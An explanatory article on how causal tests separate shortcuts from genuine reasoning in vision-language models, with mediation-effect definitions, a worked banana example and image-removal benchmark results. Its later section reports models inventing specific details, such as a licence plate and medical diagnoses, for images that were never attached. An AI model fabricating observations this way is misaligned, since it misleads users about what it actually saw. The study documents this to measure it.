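# Shortcuts and genuine reasoning in vision-language and text models: how causal tests tell them apart

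## Why a correct answer does not show that the model used the image

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. Their answers are often right, but a model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. For example, given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What is on the stove?", a model might correctly answer "a kettle". A kettle is a fair guess about any stove, and a model trained on enough text about kitchens can make that guess without the photograph.

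Researchers use causal tests to find out what a model's answer depends on. They change the image, the question or something inside the model, and record whether the answer changes.

### How an image reaches the language model

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design with three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels each (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*), and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. The projector is a small network that converts each vector into the format the language model uses to represent words. It can be as simple as a single matrix, as it was in LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes.

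A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. The converted patches, or image tokens, join the question's tokens in one sequence, and the language model processes them all as if they were words. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, outputs a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. If the question is about the colour of a banana, the model scores both "yellow" and "green" and usually outputs whichever scores higher. Most causal tests use these scores because the score for "yellow" can fall a long way without changing the output word.

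The parts can differ greatly in size. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. The language model was trained only on text, and they left it unchanged, so nearly all of the machinery that produces the answer can run without a picture. This is an extreme case, since most developers train the encoder and the language model together on images and text.

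### Visual question answering and its early results

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed visual question answering as a test of image understanding. The system receives an image and a question in ordinary language and must give a short answer. Online workers wrote three questions for each of 204,721 photographs, and ten workers answered each question. An answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten had given it. The researchers asked the question writers to stump a "smart robot" and to write questions that required the image.

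The instructions did not succeed. The best model in the study, which computed scores over the 1,000 most frequent answers, reached 57.8% accuracy. A version that received only the question reached 50.4%. People scored 40.8% without the image and 83.3% with it. The question-only model probably did better than people without the image because it had learned from the training data which answers were common in the dataset.

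*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how strong these regularities were. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because workers wrote their questions while looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask about a clock tower when there is none in view. Later papers, including *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020), round the two figures to 40% and 90%.

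Goyal and colleagues then rebalanced the data. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that does not use the image must get at least one of the two photographs wrong. The accuracy of the strongest model they tested, which was trained on the original data, fell from 60.4% on the original questions to 54.2% on the balanced ones. Another model gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. Some of these errors come from the image encoder rather than the wording of the questions, because the paired photographs look alike and a weak encoder has trouble telling them apart.

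These findings come from small models of a decade ago. Current models read images far better, but high scores without images still occur. Lee and colleagues tested their 2026 system on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images in subjects such as accounting and art. It scored 71.4% with the images and 63.6% without them, while random guessing gives 26.4%. Some of that 63.6% surely comes from real knowledge of the subjects, which is partly why such scores are hard to interpret.

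### Shortcuts, core content and genuine reasoning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Here, the word refers to the cue behind such a rule, which predicts the right answer in the data but is not the evidence the question asks about. A language prior is the answer a model favours based on the wording of the question alone, such as "tennis" for any question about sport.

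Shortcuts also occur inside images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The core content of an input is the part that by human judgement settles the answer, which in these X-rays is the lungs. The metal token is a fragment, meaning a small part of the input, such as a few pixels, image tokens or words. A fragment can also be the core content, as when the question is what number a player wears and a few pixels show it.

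Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give an example from text. Their task presents a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly"), a reason ("People can choose not to use Google") and two candidate assumptions (other search engines redirect to Google, or they don't). The system has to pick the assumption that makes the argument work. BERT, an early language model, reached 77%, three points below untrained people. When Niven and Kao trained it on the assumptions alone, without the claim or reason, it still reached 71%. The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and picking that assumption was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a negated copy of every item with the correct choice reversed, so that "not" favoured neither option. BERT's best result fell to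 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

Newer language models have subtler versions of the problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar grammatical pattern. But in controlled tests on three sizes of the open model OLMo-2, nonsense of this kind produced the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time. When key words were instead replaced with their opposites, the models still gave the original answer in 90% to 93% of cases, about as often as when the replacements were synonyms.

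A model reasons genuinely, rather than taking a shortcut, when its answer depends on the intended evidence and it uses that evidence in the intended way. For example, if the question is "What colour is the banana?", the answer should change when the banana in the picture turns from yellow to green, but not when only the wall behind it turns green. The change should also come from the model combining the question with the part of the image that shows the banana. Researchers can test this by experiment, whether or not the model has inner experience.

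Whether a model took a shortcut depends on what evidence people think it should have used, and they can disagree about that. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People would rarely disagree about a metal token on an X-ray. But for "Is it cold outside?", one person would point to the snow and another to the coats. A model that relied on the coats would score worse on a test that counts only the snow as core content.

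A model can also use the question's wording legitimately. Niu and colleagues separate "good" language context from "bad" language bias. The words "what colour" are good context because they narrow the possible answers to colours. The bias is the association of bananas with yellow. Even that association seems reasonable when the photograph is too dark to show the colour, but it becomes a fault when the banana is plainly green and the model still answers "yellow". When the banana happens to be yellow, the model depends on the association just as much, but the dependence is harder to detect because the answer is correct.

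### Why accuracy, attention and explanations leave the question open

Two rules that give the same answers on every test item get the same accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in each other's corners.

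Benchmarks often draw their test items from the same source as the training items, so a regularity that helps a model in training also helps it in testing. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, a 2018 paper, describes models that overwhelmingly identified rooms as kitchens whatever the image showed, and argues that this fault barely affected their test scores because the same answers were common in the test set.

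The problem extends to reward models, which score candidate answers according to human preference. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on images, questions and pairs of answers. On test data from the same source as the training data, the models chose the preferred answer 91.4% of the time when given the images. Removing the images at test time lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points on average. On data from other sources, with images included, accuracy averaged 68.1%. The 91.4% figure alone would therefore have given a misleading impression of how well the models judged images.

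An attention map does not by itself show that the model used the image to reach its answer either. Attention is the step in which a language model computes, for each token, how heavily to weight the vectors of the other tokens. Researchers can plot the weights on the image tokens as a heat map over the picture. A bright patch on the banana means that the weights there are high, but a weight only sets how much of a vector one layer passes on, not what later layers do with it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with regions that people had marked as the relevant evidence, and found that the deeper layers concentrated on the right region even when the final answer was wrong.

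In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharply focused attention goes with correct answers. In three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, two measures of focus had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001 and −0.012). Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another, so some answers did depend on those patches. The researchers had to mask patches to find this dependence, because the correlations did not show it. The models are small by current standards, but where the attention weights fall and what the answer depends on are different things in a model of any size.

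A model's explanation of its answer does not show whether it used the image. When asked why it answered "yellow", a model may generate the sentence "The banana in the picture is yellow." The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, and an association strong enough to produce "yellow" is strong enough to produce that sentence. The explanation may well be accurate, but its wording can't settle the question, because a merely plausible explanation can be worded identically. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is somewhat different, because the text could influence the answer, and researchers can test this by editing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

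### What an intervention adds

All of this evidence is observational, meaning that it describes the model's behaviour on whatever inputs it happened to receive. In ordinary photographs cows stand on grass, so a model that responds to cows and a model that responds to grass behave alike, however many such photographs are tested. To separate them, an experimenter can intervene by setting one variable to a chosen value, leaving the rest alone and recording what changes downstream. If the cow is on a beach instead, the two models give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise cows on beaches, and one that labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

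They also repeat a story about laboratory rats that apparently navigated a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of paint, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Recording more successful runs before then would not have shown whether the rats were using colour or smell, because either could have guided them through the maze.

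*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a simple design for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A, and instruction B with cue B. The test swaps the cues. If the robot receives instruction A with cue B and attempts task B, it has relied on the cue.

Crossing the inputs shows which input the answer depends on. To study how each input affects the answer, researchers use a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In Niu and colleagues' graph for visual question answering, the question and the image each have an arrow straight to the answer. Both also have arrows to the knowledge that the model gets by combining them, which has its own arrow to the answer. This knowledge is a mediator, a variable that lies on the path between two others.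 The direct arrow from question to answer represents the language prior, which the image can correct through the mediator. When the image shows a yellow banana, both paths favour "yellow", and the output alone does not show how much each contributed.

To separate the effect of the wording from that of the image, we can ask what the model would have answered for a given question and image if it had received the question but never combined it with the image. If the question asks the color of a banana, any remaining preference for "yellow" comes from the wording. If the banana in the image is green, that preference is pure bias. Niu and colleagues subtract this preference from the answer's score, but the counterfactual is also useful for diagnosis.

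In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug. With a neural network, a researcher can make this kind of comparison by running it twice on the same question and inserting stored internal values from one run into the other. The question then has its real value on one path and a neutral value on the other, a state that ordinary use of the model never produces. The network has to receive something in place of the image, such as a grey square, random noise or another photograph, and the measured effect can vary with the choice of this neutral value.

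## Total, direct and indirect effects, with a worked example

A network that receives the real question on one path and a neutral value on the other still produces a score for every answer. The meaning of that score depends on which path received the real question and which other score the researcher compares it with. The definitions for these comparisons come from epidemiology. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) asked how to separate the direct effect of an exposure, such as smoking, from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) gave definitions that also work when the total effect is not the sum of the effects along each path.

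One of Pearl's examples is sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex can affect the decision directly, if the employer prefers men, and indirectly, if men and women arrive with different qualifications. The direct effect is at issue in a US court ruling that Pearl quotes. The court said the central question in such cases is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same".

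### Defining the effects

Let x be the real input and x* the reference input. M(x) is the mediator's value when the network receives x. Y(x, m) is the score of a given answer when the direct path carries x and the experimenter sets the mediator to m. In ordinary use, the input also determines the mediator's value, so the score is Y(x, M(x)). The mixed score Y(x, M(x*)) uses the real input on the direct path and the mediator value from the reference run.

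The total effect (TE) is the change in the score when the input switches from reference to real and the mediator responds as it normally does:

TE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change when the input switches but the mediator keeps its reference value. In the hiring example, with men as the reference, it is the change in men's chances if employers treated their applications as though they came from women, with the men's qualifications unchanged:

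NDE = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

The total indirect effect (TIE) is what remains of the total effect after subtracting the natural direct effect. It equals the change in the score when the mediator switches to its real value while the direct path already carries the real input:

TIE = TE − NDE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change when only the mediator switches and the direct path stays at the reference. For hiring, it is the change in men's chances if they had women's qualifications and employers went on treating them as men:

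NIE = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

The total direct effect (TDE) is the total effect minus the natural indirect effect, or the change when the direct path switches while the mediator already has its real value:

TDE = TE − NIE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x))

The names vary between fields. Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's definition of the "pure" direct effect but renamed it the "natural" direct effect, as Robins and Richardson recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010). Some epidemiologists combine the two vocabularies. For example, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the NIE the "pure natural indirect effect" and the TIE the "total natural indirect effect".

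The natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value that the reference input produces, while the controlled direct effect holds it at a value the experimenter picks. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero.

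In a vision-language model, the natural and controlled direct effects are often equal. If every test item has the same blank input as its reference, the mediator's reference value is also the same for every item, and the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect at that value. The two can differ when the reference varies from item to item, for example when each item's reference is its own photograph with the bananas painted over.

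### The green bananas

Suppose the question is "What colour are the bananas?" and the photograph shows green ones. Let q stand for the question on its direct path to the answer, and k for the model's joint representation of the question and image. The reference values q* and k* come from a run with a neutral question and a neutral image. Niu and colleagues also draw an arrow directly from the image to the answer, but this example omits it to leave only two paths. The scores are fictional.

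| State | Question's direct path | Joint representation | Score of "green" | Score of "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(q*, k*) | reference | reference | 0 | 0 |
| Y(q, k*) | real | reference | 1 | 4 |
| Y(q*, k) | reference | real | 2 | 0.5 |
| Y(q, k) | real | real | 4 | 4.5 |

With both paths at their real values, "yellow" scores 4.5 and "green" scores 4, so the model answers "yellow". The effects are differences between rows:

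| Effect | Calculation | "Green" | "Yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE | Y(q, k) − Y(q*, k*) | 4 | 4.5 |
| NDE | Y(q, k*) − Y(q*, k*) | 1 | 4 |
| TIE | Y(q, k) − Y(q, k*) | 3 | 0.5 |
| NIE | Y(q*, k) − Y(q*, k*) | 2 | 0.5 |
| TDE | Y(q, k) − Y(q*, k) | 2 | 4 |

The total effect is higher for "yellow", matching the ordinary output, as it must here because both answers have the same reference score of 0. The total indirect effect is higher for "green", by 3 to 0.5. So the evidence about the colour reached the joint representation, but the language prior outweighed it. If the image encoder had failed to register the colour at all, the ordinary output would still have been "yellow", but the total indirect effect would not have been higher for "green", and the remedy would be a better encoder.

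The natural direct effect (NDE) of 4 on "yellow" is the language prior for this question. Both scores use k*, so the calculation doesn't depend on the photograph, and the NDE would still be 4 if the bananas in the picture were yellow. "Green" has an NDE of 1 rather than 0 because the words "what colour" raise the score of any colour.

Niu and colleagues subtract the language prior and choose the answer with the largest TIE. In their version, the subtracted state also has the image's direct path at its reference value, so their TIE contains everything except the question's direct effect, including whatever the image contributes on its own.

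### When the two paths interact

NDE + TIE and NIE + TDE always equal the total effect. For "green", the sums are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4. For "yellow", they are 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 and 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. The two sums match because both go from the reference state to the real one, and only the order of the steps differs. An experimenter can switch the direct path and then the mediator, which gives NDE + TIE, or the mediator and then the direct path, which gives NIE + TDE.

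The sum NDE + NIE need not equal the total effect, because it adds the first step of one route to the first step of the other. For "yellow" the sum is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, which happens to equal the total effect. For "green" it is 1 + 2 = 3, but the total effect is 4, because the remaining point appears only when both paths carry their real values.

To see why, let q and k each be 0 at the reference and 1 at the real value. The scores in the table then follow two formulas:

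"green": Y = q + 2k + qk

"yellow": Y = 4q + 0.5k

The product qk is an interaction, which means that the effect of one path depends on the value on the other. Epidemiologists calculate it from the four scores, with a formula that *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives for what it calls mediated interaction:

Interaction = Y(q, k) − Y(q*, k) − Y(q, k*) + Y(q*, k*)

The interaction is 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 for "green" and 4.5 − 0.5 − 4 + 0 = 0 for "yellow". The complete sum is therefore TE = NDE + NIE + interaction. The TIE is the NIE plus the interaction, and the TDE is the NDE plus the interaction. Adding the TIE and TDE therefore counts the interaction twice, which gives 5 for "green".

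The TIE therefore attributes 3 of the 4 points in the score for "green" to the joint representation, and the NIE attributes 2. Both are correct, but the TIE includes the whole interaction in the mediator's effect and the NIE excludes it. If a paper reports "the indirect effect" without specifying which one, readers can't tell whether the interaction is included, and this can make a large difference to the result.

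In the extreme case, the total effect can come entirely from the interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. The NDE is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated proteins, and the NIE is zero because the activated proteins do nothing without the drug. Together they do work against the disease, and the TIE and the TDE each equal this total effect.

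Pearl's identities allow for interaction by reversing the direction of one of the effects. The total effect equals the natural direct effect of going from reference to real, minus the natural indirect effect of going from real to reference. For "green", the reversed indirect effect starts at Y(q, k) = 4 and switches only the mediator, giving Y(q, k*) = 1, a change of −3. The natural direct effect is 1, so the total effect is 1 − (−3) = 4. Pearl derives the plain sum TE = NDE + NIE only for linear models, where the reversed indirect effect is always the exact negative of the forward one.

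### What cross-world independence does and does not give

Some recent work on vision-language models writes the total effect as NDE + NIE, as though this always held. *CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that speeds up a model by discarding image tokens with little influence on the output. It treats each token as an input and the network's internal values as mediators. The appendix defines the NDE and the NIE as above, then equates the total effect with their sum "under the cross-world independence assumption". The sum also appears in the main text. With the scores for "green", however, the total effect is 4 and NDE + NIE is 3.

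Cross-world independence is an assumption about populations that solves a different problem. Robins and Richardson use the example of a trial in which smoking is the treatment, high blood pressure is the mediator and a heart attack is the outcome. To find the direct effect of smoking, a researcher needs to know whether people would have heart attacks if they smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. Nobody is ever in that condition, because it combines the outcome from a world in which a person smokes with the mediator from a world in which the same person doesn't.

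The assumption is that the two are statistically unrelated. Knowing whether someone would have high blood pressure as a non-smoker must give no information about whether that person would have a heart attack as a smoker with a given blood pressure. If this holds, and no hidden common cause distorts the comparison, group averages are enough:

NDE = Σ over m of [E(Y | x, m) − E(Y | x*, m)] × P(m | x*)

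Here E is an average and P is a probability. For each mediator value m, the researcher takes the difference in the average outcome between exposed and unexposed people who have that value. The researcher then weights each difference by the share of unexposed people with that value. The assumption makes it possible to estimate, in this way, an effect that nobody can observe in any individual.

Cross-world independence doesn't rule out interaction. For a single question, a single photograph and a network with fixed weights, all the scores and mediator values are constants. A constant is statistically independent of everything, so cross-world independence holds trivially. But the scores for "green" are still 0, 1, 2 and 4, and 1 + 2 is not 4. The plain sum holds only if the interaction is zero or averages to zero over the test items.

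Zheng and colleagues also call their assumption "composition", but in Pearl's paper that name refers to a different principle. Under Pearl's principle, setting the input alone gives the same outcome as also setting the mediator to the value it would have taken with that input. This is why the ordinary score can be written as Y(x, M(x)). Pearl's principle involves only one world and does not justify the plain sum either.

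The error probably does little harm to the method itself. CausalPrune ranks tokens with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a value changes slightly. This treats the network as approximately linear, and the method never calculates the NDE and the NIE separately. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it preserved 98.4% of the original benchmark performance with 512 of 1,296 image tokens, and the error doesn't affect that figure. But it is wrong to interpret a token's total influence as a direct share plus an indirect share, with nothing left over.

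### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

In epidemiology, these effects are hard to estimate even with excellent experiments. Robins and Greenland showed that a randomised trial in which the same people spend time both with and without the exposure can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If the exposure and the intermediate variable interact, the trial can't separate them even when it also randomises a treatment that blocks the intermediate variable.

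Pearl (2014) writes in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that we cannot rerun history and measure people's responses under circumstances they did not experience. He says this limitation led researchers to neglect natural effects for nine years, until his 2001 paper set out conditions under which they could be estimated.

Those conditions remain controversial because they include cross-world independence. Robins and Richardson constructed a case in which this assumption is false and the estimated direct effect is wrong, yet every prediction about experiments on the three variables is correct. No experiment on smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks would therefore reveal the mistake. They add that an experiment on a larger set of variables can sometimes measure the effect if the exposure has separable parts. For example, a cigarette without nicotine might remove one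 path and leave another.

With a neural network, the experimenter can compute counterfactual scores by moving stored values between runs. To get Y(q, k*), the experimenter runs the model on the real question and image but inserts the k* stored from the reference run. The weights don't change between runs, and the same input gives the same scores apart from tiny rounding differences. All four scores in the banana table can be computed for this one question and photograph, so the effects can be calculated without averaging over a population or assuming cross-world independence.

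*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies the procedure to Gemma-2-27B, an open language model, using puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," whose answer is Ottawa. The researchers ran the model on two puzzles and stored its internal values. They then repeated one run, replaced one component's value with its value from the other run, and recorded how the scores changed.

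This removes the estimation problem, but the experimenter still has to choose the reference input, the scale for measuring the outcome, and the graph.

### Choosing the reference input

The choice of reference can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that k* in the banana example came from a blank image, so that Y(q, k*) for "yellow" was 4 and the TIE was 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. If k* came from a photograph of ripe bananas instead, Y(q, k*) might be 5, and the TIE would be 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. The green bananas slightly raise the score of "yellow" compared with a blank image, but lower it compared with ripe bananas. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the reference to interpret them.

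Researchers also replace a missing input in different ways. Niu and colleagues assume that without an input the model would guess every answer with equal probability, and represent this with one learned number shared by all answers. Zheng and colleagues write the reference value of an image token as zero in their formulas, but describe it as a learned vector that starts out as the average of the image tokens. A network may well respond differently to a vector of zeros than to an average token.

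The result also depends on how much of the input the experimenter replaces. The simplest test removes the image and keeps the question. In the model that Niu and colleagues built, this produces exactly the state Y(q, k*), because their joint representation takes its reference value whenever either input is missing. In most current models it does not, because the question still passes through all the layers that would have combined it with the image, and the prior can act there too. The difference between the runs with and without the image is then the total effect of the image for that question, which is useful to measure but is not the TIE of the banana example.

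### Choosing the scale

The outcome can be an answer's raw score, its probability, or whether the model's answer changes. The choice of outcome can even change the direction of an effect. Suppose that "green" and "yellow" are the only possible answers. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. With the real input, "green" scores 4 and "yellow" scores 4.5, so the probability of "yellow" is e^4.5 / (e^4 + e^4.5), or 62.2%. With the joint representation at its reference value, the scores are 1 and 4, so the score of "yellow" is lower but its probability is higher, at 95.3%.

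Switching from k* to k therefore raises the score of "yellow" by 0.5 but lowers its probability by 33 percentage points. The probability falls because the score of "green" rises by 3, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The answer is "yellow" in both states, so a researcher who counts only changed answers would conclude that the joint representation had no effect.

Interaction also depends on the scale. The raw scores for "yellow" showed no interaction, since 4 + 0.5 is 4.5. In probabilities, starting from 50%, the NDE for "yellow" is +45.3 points and the NIE is −31.8 points. These add up to 13.5 points, but the total effect is 12.2 points. This interaction arises because the conversion from scores to probabilities is not linear.

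Many researchers avoid some of these problems by using the difference between the scores of two competing answers. "Green" trails "yellow" by 3 points with k* and by only 0.5 with k. This measure shows the image's influence even though the answer stays the same, but it doesn't show which of the two scores changed.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* therefore also reports the answer's rank among all possible outputs. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the values of two of Gemma's attention heads (small units that each compute their own attention weights) with values from a puzzle about a different country. That country's capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the replacement, and it rose into the top ten at least 73% of the time. So the intervention promoted the new answer and didn't just weaken the old one.

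A change in the answer is the outcome that matters to a user who sees only the final answer, but measuring only that change can miss a strong language prior behind answers that happen to be correct.

### A direct effect is not always a shortcut

The direct path was the shortcut in the banana example, but direct effects are not always suspect. "Direct" only means that the path avoids the mediator, which the researcher chooses.

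In Niu and colleagues' graph, the question's direct effect is the language prior, and they subtract it. A study of text problems can use a graph with two paths from a problem's core meaning to the answer, one direct and one through the wording, because changing the meaning changes the words. In that graph, the direct effect is what a researcher hopes to find, and the indirect effect is the response to surface form.

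*Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) studies how to detect sarcasm in text with images, and treats the bias as the mediator. In the training data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs are unusually common in sarcastic examples, although neither makes an example sarcastic. The paper's causal graph separates this spurious context from the meaning of the text and image. Wu, Huang and Wu take the natural direct effect as the unbiased result, but their calculation subtracts the model's predictions for the spurious context alone, with the context at its real value. Apart from the weights on each subtraction, this is closer to the total direct effect, which includes any interaction between meaning and context.

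The labels "direct" and "indirect" can even swap within one paper. In its main text, *CausalPrune* defines the mediator for an image token as the internal values at all other token positions, so an influence that stays at the token's own position counts as direct. In the appendix, the mediator is the internal value at the token's own position, so the same influence counts as indirect. Its measured value at a given layer would be the same under either definition.

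Causal graphs also vary in how well they match the network. The model of Niu and colleagues has separate components for the question, the image and their combination, so each arrow in their graph corresponds to a component that an experimenter can switch off. In most current vision-language models, image tokens and question tokens pass through the same layers, and no single component is the joint representation. The experimenter has to choose which internal values count as k, and a different choice can give a different direct effect for the same model, question and photograph.

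Even with a well-matched graph, whether a path is a shortcut depends on the question. If someone shows the model the same photograph of green bananas and asks "What colour are ripe bananas?", the question alone is enough to determine the answer. The direct effect that misled the model before now reflects knowledge it should use, and choosing the answer with the largest TIE could change a correct "yellow" to "green".

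## Taking the image away: what models answer without it

Researchers usually remove the images from a whole benchmark at once and compare the model's scores with and without them.

### How to run the test

The researcher runs the model on every question with its image, then again with the same wording but no image. The researcher can also replace the image with a black rectangle or random noise. A separate language model with no image encoder can serve as another text-only control.

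The score without images also needs a comparison with guessing. Chance is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for questions with four options, but a model can beat chance by always giving the same answer if that answer is common enough. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that "2" is the answer to over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms.

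In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) ran most of these conditions on seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In POPE, one of their benchmarks, the model has to say whether a named object appears in a photograph. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

| Input | POPE accuracy, lowest to highest of the seven models |
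|---|---|
| Full image | 94–98% |
| 75% of the picture blacked out | 76–81% |
| Image mixed with 75% noise | 54–75% |
| No image | 50–57% |

With no image, most of the models scored the same as if they had always answered "yes", so the wording of POPE's questions reveals almost nothing about the answers. But the models did not need much of the image. When Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model, accuracy fell by only about 3% in two models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted.

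The encoder mixes information between patches before it outputs the tokens, so the surviving tokens can describe parts of the picture whose own tokens are missing. Blacking out 75% of the picture before encoding lowered the seven models' scores by 14 to 19 percentage points. Some questions also require little detail, such as whether a photograph contains a bus.

An object's surroundings also help models answer. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", the researchers painted the object black along its exact outline, and the models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time. The outline alone can be enough to recognise an object such as a giraffe. When the researchers covered the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides the outline, the models answered "yes" 44% to 84% of the time.

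Not every benchmark gives a result as clean as POPE's when the images are removed. On A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday knowledge, the seven models scored 38% to 51% with no image. Lan and colleagues describe this as near chance, but A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions normally have four options, which would put chance at 25%.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

When an upload fails, a user would want the model to report that no image arrived. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories and sent them with no image attached to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt.

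On average, every model answered without doing either more than 60% of the time. This rate, which the researchers call the mirage rate, rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. The models invented specific details. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

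Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times per kind. It diagnosed a disease more often than it answered "normal" or refused. However, the prompts falsely stated that one image was attached, which raised the mirage rate in a separate test. The models also described missing images less often in the companies' own chat apps than through the APIs that the study used.

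### How much of the score remains

The same study compared scores with and without images for GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. On average, each model kept 70% to 80% of its usual score without images. Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to compare the scores directly for three of the models and three of the benchmarks. The last column gives accuracy with images on a filtered set of questions, explained later in this section.

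| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
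| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

The share of its score that a model keeps without images overstates how well it can answer without them, because that share includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 47.9 of its 76.0 points on MMMU-Pro, or 63%. The questions had four options, so random guessing would score 25 points with or without images. After subtracting those points from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept 22.9 of 51 points, or 45%. The problem is worst for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark on which the study used only yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% there with images and guessed at random without them would keep about 71% of its score.

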